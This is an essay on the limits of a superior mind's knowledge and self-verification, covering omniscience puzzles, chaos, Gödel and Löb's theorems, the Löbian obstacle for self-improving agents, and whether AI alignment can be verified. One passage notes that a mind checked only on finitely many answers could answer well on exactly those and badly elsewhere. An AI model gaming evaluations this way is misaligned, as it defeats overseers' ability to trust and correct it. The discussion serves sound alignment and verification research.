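Philosophers have mostly discussed complete knowledge in its extreme form, omniscience, which they usually define as knowing every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* distinguishes this from infallibility, the inability to hold a false belief. An infallible being could still be ignorant of a great deal, so a superior mind's record of never being wrong would not show that it had missed nothing.

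An omniscient mind misses nothing by definition, but it may not be able to know that it misses nothing. Roland Puccetti raised this difficulty in *Is Omniscience Possible?* (1963). An omniscient being would have to know, among other things, that no facts are unknown to it. A librarian can confirm that every book in her catalogue is on the shelves, but she can't learn from the catalogue whether the library owns a book that nobody catalogued. She could add the entry "this catalogue is complete", but an incomplete catalogue could contain the same entry.

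Hutchings disagreed with Puccetti in *Can we say that omniscience is impossible?* (1963), as did Fred Newman in *Omniscience Is Possible* (1964). In *Can God Know That He Is God?* (1980), Richard Creel distinguished a strong sense of "know" from looser ones. He suggested in a footnote that where knowledge is impossible, holding true opinions would suit a perfect being better than suspending judgement. Such a being could be right about everything, and correctly believe that it was, without knowing it in the strong sense.

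### Hiders

The philosopher Robert Bass made the problem more precise by inventing hiders, which are beings that can conceal their existence perfectly from every other mind. Bass asked what they would mean for Todd, an otherwise unremarkable man who supposedly knows everything:

1. If a hider is in hiding, there is a truth that Todd doesn't know, namely that it exists.
2. If there are no hiders but there could be, everything seems to Todd exactly as it would if one were hiding. If he believes there are none, he is right only by luck, so he doesn't know it.
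3. If hiders are impossible but Todd doesn't know that, he still can't tell whether there are any, and he has also missed the truth that they are impossible.
4. So Todd is omniscient only if he knows that hiders are impossible.

It is hard to see how Todd could know that there are no hiders. Hiders might be impossible in themselves, like round squares, but Bass found no contradiction in the idea. Some other fact might exclude them, such as the existence of a "finder", from whom nothing could hide. But Todd can't know that someone is a finder unless he already knows that nothing is hiding from that person.

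God can't rule out hiders by reasoning that he created everything and didn't create any hiders. Bass replied to this argument that, on the traditional view, nobody created God. So God can't assume that he made everything that exists, and a hider could be a second uncreated being.

Bass then supposed that somebody has a proof that an omniscient being exists. He was thinking of the ontological argument, which is meant to prove God's existence from the idea of a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. The proof would rule out hiders, but its reader, whom Bass called the Arguer, would still have to show that he was the omniscient being. Bass called this the identification problem. Similarly, people in a hall could have proof that one of them holds the winning lottery ticket without knowing who holds it.

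The Arguer has no evidence as conclusive as the tickets that people in the hall can look at. He may remember an infinite past, but another being may have secretly kept him in existence throughout it. He may never have failed at anything, but perhaps he has never tried anything beyond his powers, or perhaps someone helped him without his noticing. The same difficulty affects John Martin Fischer's suggestion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that God can "bootstrap" his way to certainty about the future. Fischer thinks God can infer that whatever he believes about the future is true because he knows that he is omniscient, but God would first have to know that he is omniscient.

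Bass concluded that there is no omniscient being, because such a being would know that it was omniscient and no being can know that. He conceded that he had not shown hiders to be possible. They might be impossible in a way nobody can demonstrate, even though we can find no contradiction in the idea. In his view, hiders and omniscience cannot both be possible, and nobody can show which of them is. He thought the identification problem would remain either way.

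The second step of the argument about Todd is open to question. Bass allowed that a woman named Susan can know that it is raining even if she can't rule out that a film crew is deceiving her with special effects. She formed her belief responsibly from good evidence, so it is not right merely by luck. Todd might say the same of his belief that there are no hiders. Bass answered that nobody could ever know whether a perfect hider exists, so Todd can know that there are none only if hiders are impossible. But people often reject things that would make no observable difference because a simpler account explains just as much. If this reasoning can give us knowledge, Todd could know that there are no hiders, although he still could not be certain.

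A finite superior mind doesn't claim to know everything. It needs only the facts relevant to its question, so the mere possibility of hiders need not trouble it. If it were forecasting the course of an ocean current, a hider that never affected anything would not matter. But the mind could never be certain of its forecast, because a hider might plan to divert the current in forty years, or a natural influence that had left no trace so far might change it. The identification problem also applies here. If someone proved that any mind of a certain kind has all the evidence about currents, the superior mind would still need to find out whether it was a mind of that kind.

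In a footnote, Bass described a less extreme hider, which some minds can detect and others cannot. Martians might detect things that are hidden from humans but miss things that Jupiterians can detect, and the Jupiterians would miss others. He used this to suggest that there may be no greatest possible amount of knowledge, just as there is no largest whole number. For a finite mind, these relative hiders are a more serious worry than perfect ones, because some have existed. Viruses, for example, killed people for thousands of years before anyone could detect them.

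A mind can sometimes estimate how much it has missed. Suppose two proofreaders read the same book independently. One finds 40 misprints and the other finds 30, and 24 of the misprints are on both lists. The second reader caught 24 of the first reader's 40, or 60 per cent. If she also caught 60 per cent of all the misprints, the total is

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50.

Two people who proofread a book separately can estimate how many misprints it contains from how many they both found. If the estimate is 50 and together they have found 46, about four are left. A superior mind with two independent ways of looking for influences on the current could make a similar estimate. But the method assumes that the misprints one reader misses are no harder for the other to find. If the book misquotes a poem that neither reader knows, neither will notice, and the estimate will leave that error out.

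### Knowing which mind one is

Even a mind that knew every fact about the world might not know its own place in it. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know all this, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, so a god could not find out by looking at what was being thrown, because he could not tell where he was seeing it from.

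In *Problems with Omniscience*, the philosopher Patrick Grim argued against omniscience using a case borrowed from John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever is making the mess, then realises that the sugar is coming from a torn sack in his own trolley. Before that, he might have known that the man in the mirror at the end of the aisle was making a mess, without knowing that he was that man. Grim argued that nobody else can know what the shopper knows when he thinks "I am making a mess", and so no other being knows everything.

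Perry thought that the shopper comes to believe the same thing in a new way, so God could know it too. Grim objected that the shopper has plainly learned something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the dispute by defining an omniscient being as one that knows what is true from every perspective, but must think "I am making a mess" only if that is true from its own. This is reasonable, since God would be mistaken to think that he was making a mess. Lewis's gods would still not be omniscient, because neither knows what is true from his own perspective.

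This kind of ignorance could affect a finite mind just as easily. Grim pointed out that a person who knows that a meeting starts at noon won't hurry unless he also knows that it is noon now. Similarly, a superior mind might know what year the current will slow down but not what year it is now. It could usually find out from a calendar. It would be unable to tell only if two situations gave it the same evidence, as they might if there were two identical copies of it in identical rooms.

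### Whether there are such things as all the truths

Grim also argued that nobody can know all the truths because there is no such collection. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that *T* is the set of all truths.
2. Consider every group that can be made from members of *T*, including the empty group and *T* itself.
3. Pick one truth, *t*. For each group, it is true either that *t* belongs to it or that *t* does not. So there is a different truth for every group.
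4. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any set has more of these groups than it has members.
5. So there are more truths than *T* contains, and *T* was not the set of all truths.

Three truths can form 2³ = 8 groups, which gives eight truths about those groups. Those eight truths can form 2⁸ = 256 groups. Cantor's proof also covers infinite sets.

Alvin Plantinga replied that a being could know every truth without there being a set of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he noted that a parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet it makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or false. Grim answered that he doesn't need sets, because for any truths, such as those a particular being knows, there are too many truths about them to pair off one to one with the originals. But Grim seems to be making a claim about all truths, and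 it is hard to see how he can if there is no such thing as all the truths.

Whoever is right, Grim's argument hardly affects a finite superior mind, which already knows it has missed some truths. The additional truths in his argument are mostly of no interest, such as that *t* does not belong to a certain group. They have no bearing on an ocean current, and the argument doesn't show that there are ever too many relevant facts to collect.

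Another of Grim's arguments applies to every mind. Consider the sentence "Micromegas does not believe that this sentence is true." If Voltaire's giant believes it, it is false and he has made a mistake. If he doesn't, it is true and he has missed it. In the second case humans can see that the sentence is true, so they know something that a far better mind cannot believe without being wrong. Grim (1983), in *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, thought the most plausible reply was that sentences like this don't express anything that could be true or false. Even if they do, a mind could miss such truths and still forecast currents well.

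Dennis Whitcomb argued that an omniscient being's knowledge would have to depend partly on itself. He used the idea of grounding. One fact grounds another, at least partly, when the second holds because of the first, as a party may be noisy because the guests are shouting. Harvard's *An Application in the Philosophy of Religion* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a simplified version of his argument:

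1. Suppose that God knows every fact.
2. It is then a fact that God knows every fact, so he knows that too.
3. Knowledge depends partly on the fact known. So God knows that he knows every fact partly because he does know every fact.
4. A general fact depends partly on its instances. Everyone at a table has eaten partly because Ann has eaten. Likewise, God knows every fact partly because he knows this particular one, that he knows every fact.
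5. So each of these two facts holds partly because of the other, which is impossible.

Peels (2012), in *Is omniscience impossible?*, replied that this reasoning would prove too much. Among other things, it would imply that nobody knows that anybody has knowledge, and even that there are no truths. The Harvard notes contain a similar worry. A woman knows that she knows something partly because she does know something. But knowing that she knows something is itself knowing something, so by the same reasoning her knowledge would be circular.

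Peels also suggested where Whitcomb's argument goes wrong. The full argument assumes that if one fact grounds a second and the second grounds a third, the first grounds the third. Peels thought that Whitcomb had used "grounding" for two different relations, and that this assumption fails when the argument mixes them. His reply is convincing even without this diagnosis, because people obviously know that they know some things. If Whitcomb's argument worked, it would be a problem for every mind that knows anything about its own knowledge, including a finite superior one, but it almost certainly doesn't work.

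### Evidence that cannot be had

Some relevant facts are out of reach even though nobody is hiding them, because information can't travel faster than light. If a star thirty light-years away flared up today, no mind on Earth could learn of it for thirty years, but the flare could affect the Earth within the fifty years of the forecast. A mind in one place therefore can't have all the evidence about what will happen there in fifty years. Stars that far away have almost no influence on ocean currents, so in practice the mind could probably ignore this gap.

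Errors of measurement cause more trouble, because in chaotic systems, such as the weather, they grow exponentially. Suppose the error starts at *e* and doubles every second, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*. Then the forecast lasts for

log₂(*E* ÷ *e*) seconds.

Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds about ten seconds (log₂ 1,000), and a million times more accurately adds about twenty. To add an hour, the mind would have to improve its measurements by a factor of 2³⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than a thousand digits.

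*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to answer Laplace, whose imagined intelligence starts with exact information. It considers a mind that can think without limit but must obey the laws of physics. Such a mind has instruments of limited precision and theories tested only in some conditions, and it leaves out some outside forces. It could reduce some of these uncertainties, but quantum mechanics limits how precisely anything can be measured. Ganguly (2025) also treats this as a limit on intelligence, since even a system with no randomness can be predicted only for a finite time if the observations are not perfectly precise.

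Pinball makes the limit easy to see. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold every time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5¹² ≈ 244 million,

which is enough to turn the width of an atom into a couple of centimetres, about the width of a disk. No one can launch the ball more precisely than that, so no amount of thinking will tell a mind where the ball will be after many more bounces.

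A mind can know about the gap that chaos leaves in its knowledge, unlike the gap left by something that hides from it. If the mind knows how fast errors grow and how accurate its measurements are, it can calculate roughly when its forecast will stop being useful. It still won't know whether it has overlooked some other influence.

Some features of a chaotic system can be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day fifty years from now, but London will almost certainly be warmer that July than that January. Heninger and Johnson noted that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superior mind might predict them better than humans do. In more complicated systems, the statistics can change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started. So the mind might be able to forecast the average strength of the ocean current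 but not its swirls on a given day. If the current could settle into either of two patterns, even the average might be unpredictable.

Heninger and Johnson suspected that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to what people do or stops somewhere in between.

A mind can also achieve a great deal without long-range forecasts. A good pinball player watches the ball and hits it with a flipper when it comes near, without predicting the next twelve bounces. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that these limits on prediction would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Chaos limits how far ahead a mind can predict, but within that limit the mind could still do much better than humans at everything.

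The limit is also useful to humans. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. A superior mind might be able to predict the weather somewhat further ahead, but if it said that a storm would hit Lisbon on a particular afternoon fifty years from now, people would have a good reason not to believe it.

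## Whether it could prove its own reasoning sound

A mind with reliable senses and all the relevant facts could still reason badly, so it might want a proof that its reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel discovered a limit on such proofs. The limit applies to any consistent reasoning that follows fixed rules and includes a modest amount of arithmetic.

### Formal systems

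A formal system has a precise language, axioms stated in that language, and rules for deriving other statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, just as a false story can be free of contradictions.

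### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if a computer program could list its axioms and it includes enough arithmetic. Peano arithmetic is more than enough. The arithmetic matters because Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Statements about what the system can prove then become statements about numbers, which can be expressed in the system itself.

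If S can't prove that it is consistent, it can't prove that it is sound either. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short proof of this that doesn't go through consistency. Write □P for "S proves P". The claim "if this is provable, it is true" is then □P → P. Suppose S proves this claim for every statement P. Gödel's method produces a statement G for which S proves

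G ↔ ¬□G,

so that G is true exactly when S does not prove it. Then:

1. S proves □G → ¬G, because of how G was constructed.
2. S proves □G → G, by the supposition.
3. So S proves ¬□G, since □G would imply both G and its denial.
4. So S proves G, again because of how G was constructed.
5. So S proves □G, because S can confirm by arithmetic that the proof in step 4 is a proof.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so S is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove □P → P for every P.

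In 1955 Martin Löb showed that S can hardly prove any of these claims. His theorem is that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. It requires a little more of S than the argument above:

- Whenever S proves P, it also proves □P.
- S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- S proves □P → □□P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the statement 0 = 1. The claim □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then means that S does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that S is consistent. If S proved that claim, by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

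*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a system can prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. Suppose a mind that reasons within a formal system S wonders whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Before looking for a proof, it might want to establish that any proof it finds will be correct. But if it could prove that, it could already prove that every such number is the sum of two primes.

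Set theory gives a stranger example. Its standard axioms, called ZFC, are infinite in number, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them, so a contradiction in ZFC would come from some finite group of axioms. For every finite group, ZFC proves that the group is consistent. ZFC even proves that it has such a proof for every finite group. To prove that ZFC as a whole is consistent, it would only remain to go from "ZFC proves that this group is consistent" to "this group is consistent" for every group. That is a step from □P to P, and if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the step is safe for all the groups at once.

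The same problem affects theories of knowledge. If □P means "the mind knows P", then □P → P is the claim that whatever the mind knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow statements like G, and offers two that stay consistent. Löb's third condition is the KK principle, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Rejecting that principle, as Williamson does, would not avoid the contradiction, because steps 1 to 5 do not use it.

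### Stronger and weaker systems

Another system can often prove what S cannot. Let S₁ be S with □P → P added as an axiom for every statement P in the language of S. Then S₁ proves, for each such statement, that if S proves it, it is true. But S₁ is also a formal system, so it can't do the same for itself. Doing this for S₁ takes a further system S₂, doing it for S₂ takes S₃, and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind and showed how to continue them after all the finite steps by combining S, S₁, S₂ and so on into one larger system, though that system has the same limitation.

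The proof in S₁ gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts S, because S₁ contains all of S. A better proof explains why the axioms of S are true and why its rules lead only from truths to truths, but this requires a concept of truth that S does not have. In 1936, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent using only a weak part of it, together with a principle about infinite orderings that is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. Unlike S₁, his method does not contain all of the system it proves consistent, though a doubter can still question the extra principle.

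Many philosophers think that anyone who accepts S is already committed to accepting that S is sound. Halbach suspects this commitment is "a delusion". He thinks people piece together an informal proof of soundness using a concept of truth, or something equally strong, and then forget that they used it.

Halbach also gives an example in which a mind that kept endorsing its own reasoning would reach a contradiction. He starts with a theory of arithmetic that has a word for "true", which can apply to sentences containing that word. He then adds the claim that everything the theory proves is true, adds the same claim about the enlarged theory, and so on. The claim that everything provable at any of these finite stages is true produces a contradiction. A mind that checked its arithmetic at each stage would have had no warning, because every finite stage proves only truths about numbers. Halbach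 leaves open whether the theory he started from was a reasonable one to accept.

### When one agent knows that another is truthful

Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved something similar about minds that assess one another. Everything his agents know is true, and they know everything that follows logically from it. A computer program could list everything an agent knows.

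Alexander ranks the agents by ordinals, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on. He uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals is a name for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals, so a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal that it can name and knows to be an ordinal.

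Suppose that agent A knows which program lists agent B's knowledge, and also knows that B is truthful.

1. A can write a program that prints every name that B knows to be the name of an ordinal.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all of these really are names of ordinals.
3. So A knows that its own program is also the name of an ordinal, which is larger than every ordinal that B can name in this way.
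4. So A has a higher level than B.

Alexander calls this kind of knowledge total endorsement. No agent can totally endorse itself, since its level would have to be higher than its own level. The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that no such agent can know both its own program and its own truthfulness, though it can know either alone. An endless chain of agents, each totally endorsing the next, is also impossible because every descending series of ordinals ends. However, an agent can have a higher level than another without totally endorsing it.

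If humans knew a superior mind's program and knew that the mind was truthful, they would outrank it on this measure. But the measure ignores time, so a woman who could reason forever might outrank a mind that beats her at everything she tries in her life. Humans might also have good evidence that a mind is truthful without knowing its program, a case Alexander's theorem does not cover.

Alexander thought his result was evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines that do the same in turn. He argued that a designer knows the program it has written and would presumably know that its creation is truthful about mathematics. The second assumption is doubtful, because programmers often write programs without knowing whether they are correct. Alexander himself noted that the first could fail too, since two machines could each write half of a third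 and keep their halves secret from each other, so that neither knew the whole program.

### What the theorems leave open

A superior mind's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including the statement that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system that meets the theorem's other conditions and proves its own consistency must be inconsistent, so humans who received such a proof should be alarmed. Even without the theorem, the proof would be epistemically circular, as in Reid's example of taking a man's own word that he is honest.

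A system can also be sound without being able to prove that it is. Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and its axioms seem plainly true of the counting numbers. These are good reasons to believe it is sound, though they aren't proofs within Peano arithmetic. Mathematicians can also use set theory, a stronger system, to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

A mind could be free of contradictions and still hold a false belief about arithmetic, so consistency alone would not make its reasoning sound. It might, for example, accept Peano arithmetic together with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, that axiom is false, but the combined system is still consistent. A contradiction in it would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

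A superior mind need not be a single formal system. Like mathematicians, it could change its axioms, withdraw mistaken proofs and ask colleagues for help. If it were a computer cut off from the world, a program could list every statement about numbers it would ever make. Gödel's theorem would apply to that list if the mind never withdrew a statement and the list were consistent and contained enough arithmetic and all its own logical consequences. A mind that sometimes corrects itself avoids this, but only because some of its statements are wrong.

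### Systems that assert their own consistency

The American logician Dan Willard found consistent systems that can prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic. Willard took subtraction and division as basic and defined addition and multiplication from them. A mind limited to such a system could confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by 97. But it could not prove that any two numbers have a product, and in some versions it could not prove that they have a sum.

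This matters because multiplication produces enormous numbers very quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times in a row gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument needs very large numbers to stand for proofs about proofs, and Willard's systems can't prove that all of them exist. His systems can still contain a great deal of mathematics, including, in suitable wording, every theorem of Peano arithmetic that some simple rule holds for every number.

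Willard made each system's consistency one of its axioms, so the system can prove it in one line. The claim is believable because he separately proved, using stronger mathematics, that adding the axiom causes no contradiction. A superior mind that adopted one of his systems would lose some elementary arithmetic and would still have to go outside the system for a good reason to trust it.

### Approving a more capable successor

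A mind that designs a better mind has a practical reason to want a proof that its own reasoning is sound. It cannot predict in detail what its successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also could not predict its moves. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection*, they knew how it searched for moves, and this gave them good reason to think it would try to win and would do so effectively. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how a mind could reason in this general way about its more intelligent successors.

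Suppose a mind reasons within S and wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe. To approve the design, the mind has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This is the claim □P → P again, for every action the successor might consider. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. According to *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), it can prevent a mind from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.

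The mind would have no such difficulty with a single action, because it could check each line of the successor's proof if the successor handed it over. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates permission for a particular action from general permission to delegate, and only the second requires the mind to affirm every judgement the successor might make. But a mind that had to check every proof before the successor could act would lose much of the benefit of a faster successor.

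Each mind could also use a weaker system than its predecessor. A mind that reasons within S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈, and so on. The successors may be faster, but each can prove less than the one before, and the tenth uses S.

A mind that assumes its later reasoning will be right can go wrong in a different way. For example, a machine might have to press a button eventually, on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version of itself will either press the button or prove that a later version will. It assumes that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true, so it concludes that the button will be pressed, and waits. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button, even though each day it has a proof that the button will be pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

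There are partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, while their power to prove things never falls below a chosen level. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such results cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full proof with a weaker requirement, that the successor be approximately trustworthy for a limited time. That may be reasonable for a mind that can check again later, but it is less useful if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

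### Probabilities instead of proofs

A mind could also settle for being very confident. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true, and the program revises its prices every day. It counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

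A logical inductor eventually has good reason to trust itself, in a certain sense. Suppose it considers the possibility that on some later day it will give a statement a probability above 90 per cent. On that supposition, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90 per cent today. In symbols,

P(statement | later probability > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least roughly". It also learns to be almost certain that there is no contradiction in Peano arithmetic with a proof shorter than some enormous length, and it can let that length grow very fast from day to day.

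Statements like G do not cause a contradiction for the inductor. One example is the statement "today's probability for this statement is below 50 per cent". If the probability were clearly below 50 per cent, the statement would be true and the ticket would be too cheap. If it were clearly above, the statement would be false and the ticket would be too expensive. The inductor's probability settles very close to 50 per cent, where traders can't exploit it.

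These results hold only in the long run, and in general nobody can say how long that is. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow for practical use. If Peano arithmetic is sound, an inductor that learns only from its proofs never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The probability it assigns to that statement settles somewhere between 0 and 1. The inductor relies on its later probabilities without a proof that they will be right.

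*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a similar approach to minds that make decisions. It credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their own properties over time.

### A question that a trusted mind cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, used Gödel's method to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

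Their main example is a system that examines computer programs and may announce that a program always halts, meaning that it finishes whatever input it receives. They construct a troublesome program, *Gödel_program*, which takes as its input another program P and a record T of the system examining P. It does the following:

1. If T is not a genuine record of the system examining P, stop.
2. If T does not end with the verdict that P always halts, stop.
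3. Otherwise, run P on the input (P, T), and then give a different output from the one P gave.

If the system is accurate, *Gödel_program* always halts, because it runs P only after the system has correctly announced that P halts. But the system can never announce this about *Gödel_program*. If it did, somebody could give *Gödel_program* a copy of itself and the record of that announcement. In step 3, *Gödel_program* would then have to give a different output from its own, which is impossible. So people who trust the system can prove that *Gödel_program* always halts, even though the system can never announce it.

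The humans' proof assumes that the system is accurate, and it fails if that assumption is false. The system may be able to prove that *Gödel_program* always halts if the system is accurate, but it cannot drop the "if". So the humans have an extra premise rather than better reasoning, and a second machine with the same premise could give the same proof. The case resembles the sentence that Micromegas cannot believe without being wrong.

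Training the system to recognise *Gödel_program* would not help for long, because the same method produces another such program for the improved system. Allowing for some error doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan considered a system that always finishes and whose stated probabilities are never off by more than 0.25. They showed that there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but about which this system can't give an answer. They also showed that, for almost any time limit, there are questions with short proofs that an accurate, trusted system can't answer within that limit.

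Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do something no machine can, which is to see that statements like G are true. A common reply is that humans can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and they can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

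### Who verifies the verifier

If a mind can't prove its own soundness, somebody else might verify it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a verifier can do in general. If some programs have a property that depends only on what they do, and others lack it, no program can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as being under a hundred lines long.

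Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the number 7. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if M halts, so the checker could tell us whether M halts. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, so the checker can't exist.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June of that year, argued from Rice's theorem that the verification of a mind that can rewrite itself never ends. His argument runs roughly as follows:

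1. No program can tell in general whether such a mind will still be safe after it rewrites itself.
2. A supervisor that could examine everything the mind might do would have to be as general as the mind.
3. So no program can tell in general whether the supervisor will continue to work correctly either.
4. A second supervisor, placed over the first, has the same problem, and so does a third.
5. So however many supervisors there are, the last one is unverified.

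The argument goes wrong when it moves from supervisors in general to a particular one. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. For one particular program, the answer is either yes or no, and somebody may be able to find it. It is easy to prove that a program that doubles any whole number it receives will always output an even number. But nobody knows whether a program would ever stop if it searched for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stopped only when it found one. Rice's theorem doesn't settle which of these programs a given superior mind would resemble.

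One of the preprint's examples shows the same gap. The property to preserve is giving an answer to every input, and the rewriting removes the answers to all inputs except 0. No program has the property after this change, so the right answer to whether a program will still have it is always "no". Gumbau Mezquita concluded that no program can determine this, even for a program known to have the property beforehand, but the hard part was finding out whether the program had the property to begin with.

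Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system by going through all its possibilities, though this may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. He also proves that if a verifier looks at only finitely many of a mind's answers, the mind could give good answers to exactly those questions and bad ones to all the rest. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a verifier who can read the program can also reason about its code. For example, the verifier can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers always gives even answers without trying every number.

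The second step of the argument is also open to question, because a verifier need not be as capable as the mind it checks if that mind has to supply proofs. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that people can prove things about a system that rewrites itself if every change it makes to itself must carry a proof. A simple program can check those proofs line by line, as programs already do for some human mathematics. Gumbau Mezquita points out that under this approach the mind must give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

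The checker could not prove its own logic sound, so any proof it accepted would still need further support. The regress could end in a program short enough for many people to read and test, and in rules of logic that they already had good reason to accept.

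## How humans could check an answer they could not have found

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but his method did not reveal its factors. Eric Temple Bell, a popular historian of mathematics, told the story of how Frank Nelson Cole presented them at a meeting in 1903. Without a word, Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard. On the other side he multiplied

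193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

The results agreed. Cole later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but his audience could check them in a few minutes without knowing how he had found them.

The difference is much greater for larger numbers. In 2020 researchers factorised RSA-250, a 250-digit number, with a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second. If a superior mind could factorise such numbers instantly, humans could confirm every answer it gave.

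### Is finding harder than checking?

Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the time grows as n³, doubling the length n makes the method take eight times as long, whereas if it grows as 2ⁿ, adding just one digit doubles the time. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some fast method can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast method can check.

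One question in NP is whether three colours are enough for a given map, if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Anyone who finds a suitable colouring can show it to others, who can check it border by border.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can answer it quickly without using the certificate. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and others proved that some questions in NP, including the one about three colours, are as hard as any in the class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so it is still a conjecture that finding a certificate can be much harder, in this sense, than checking one.

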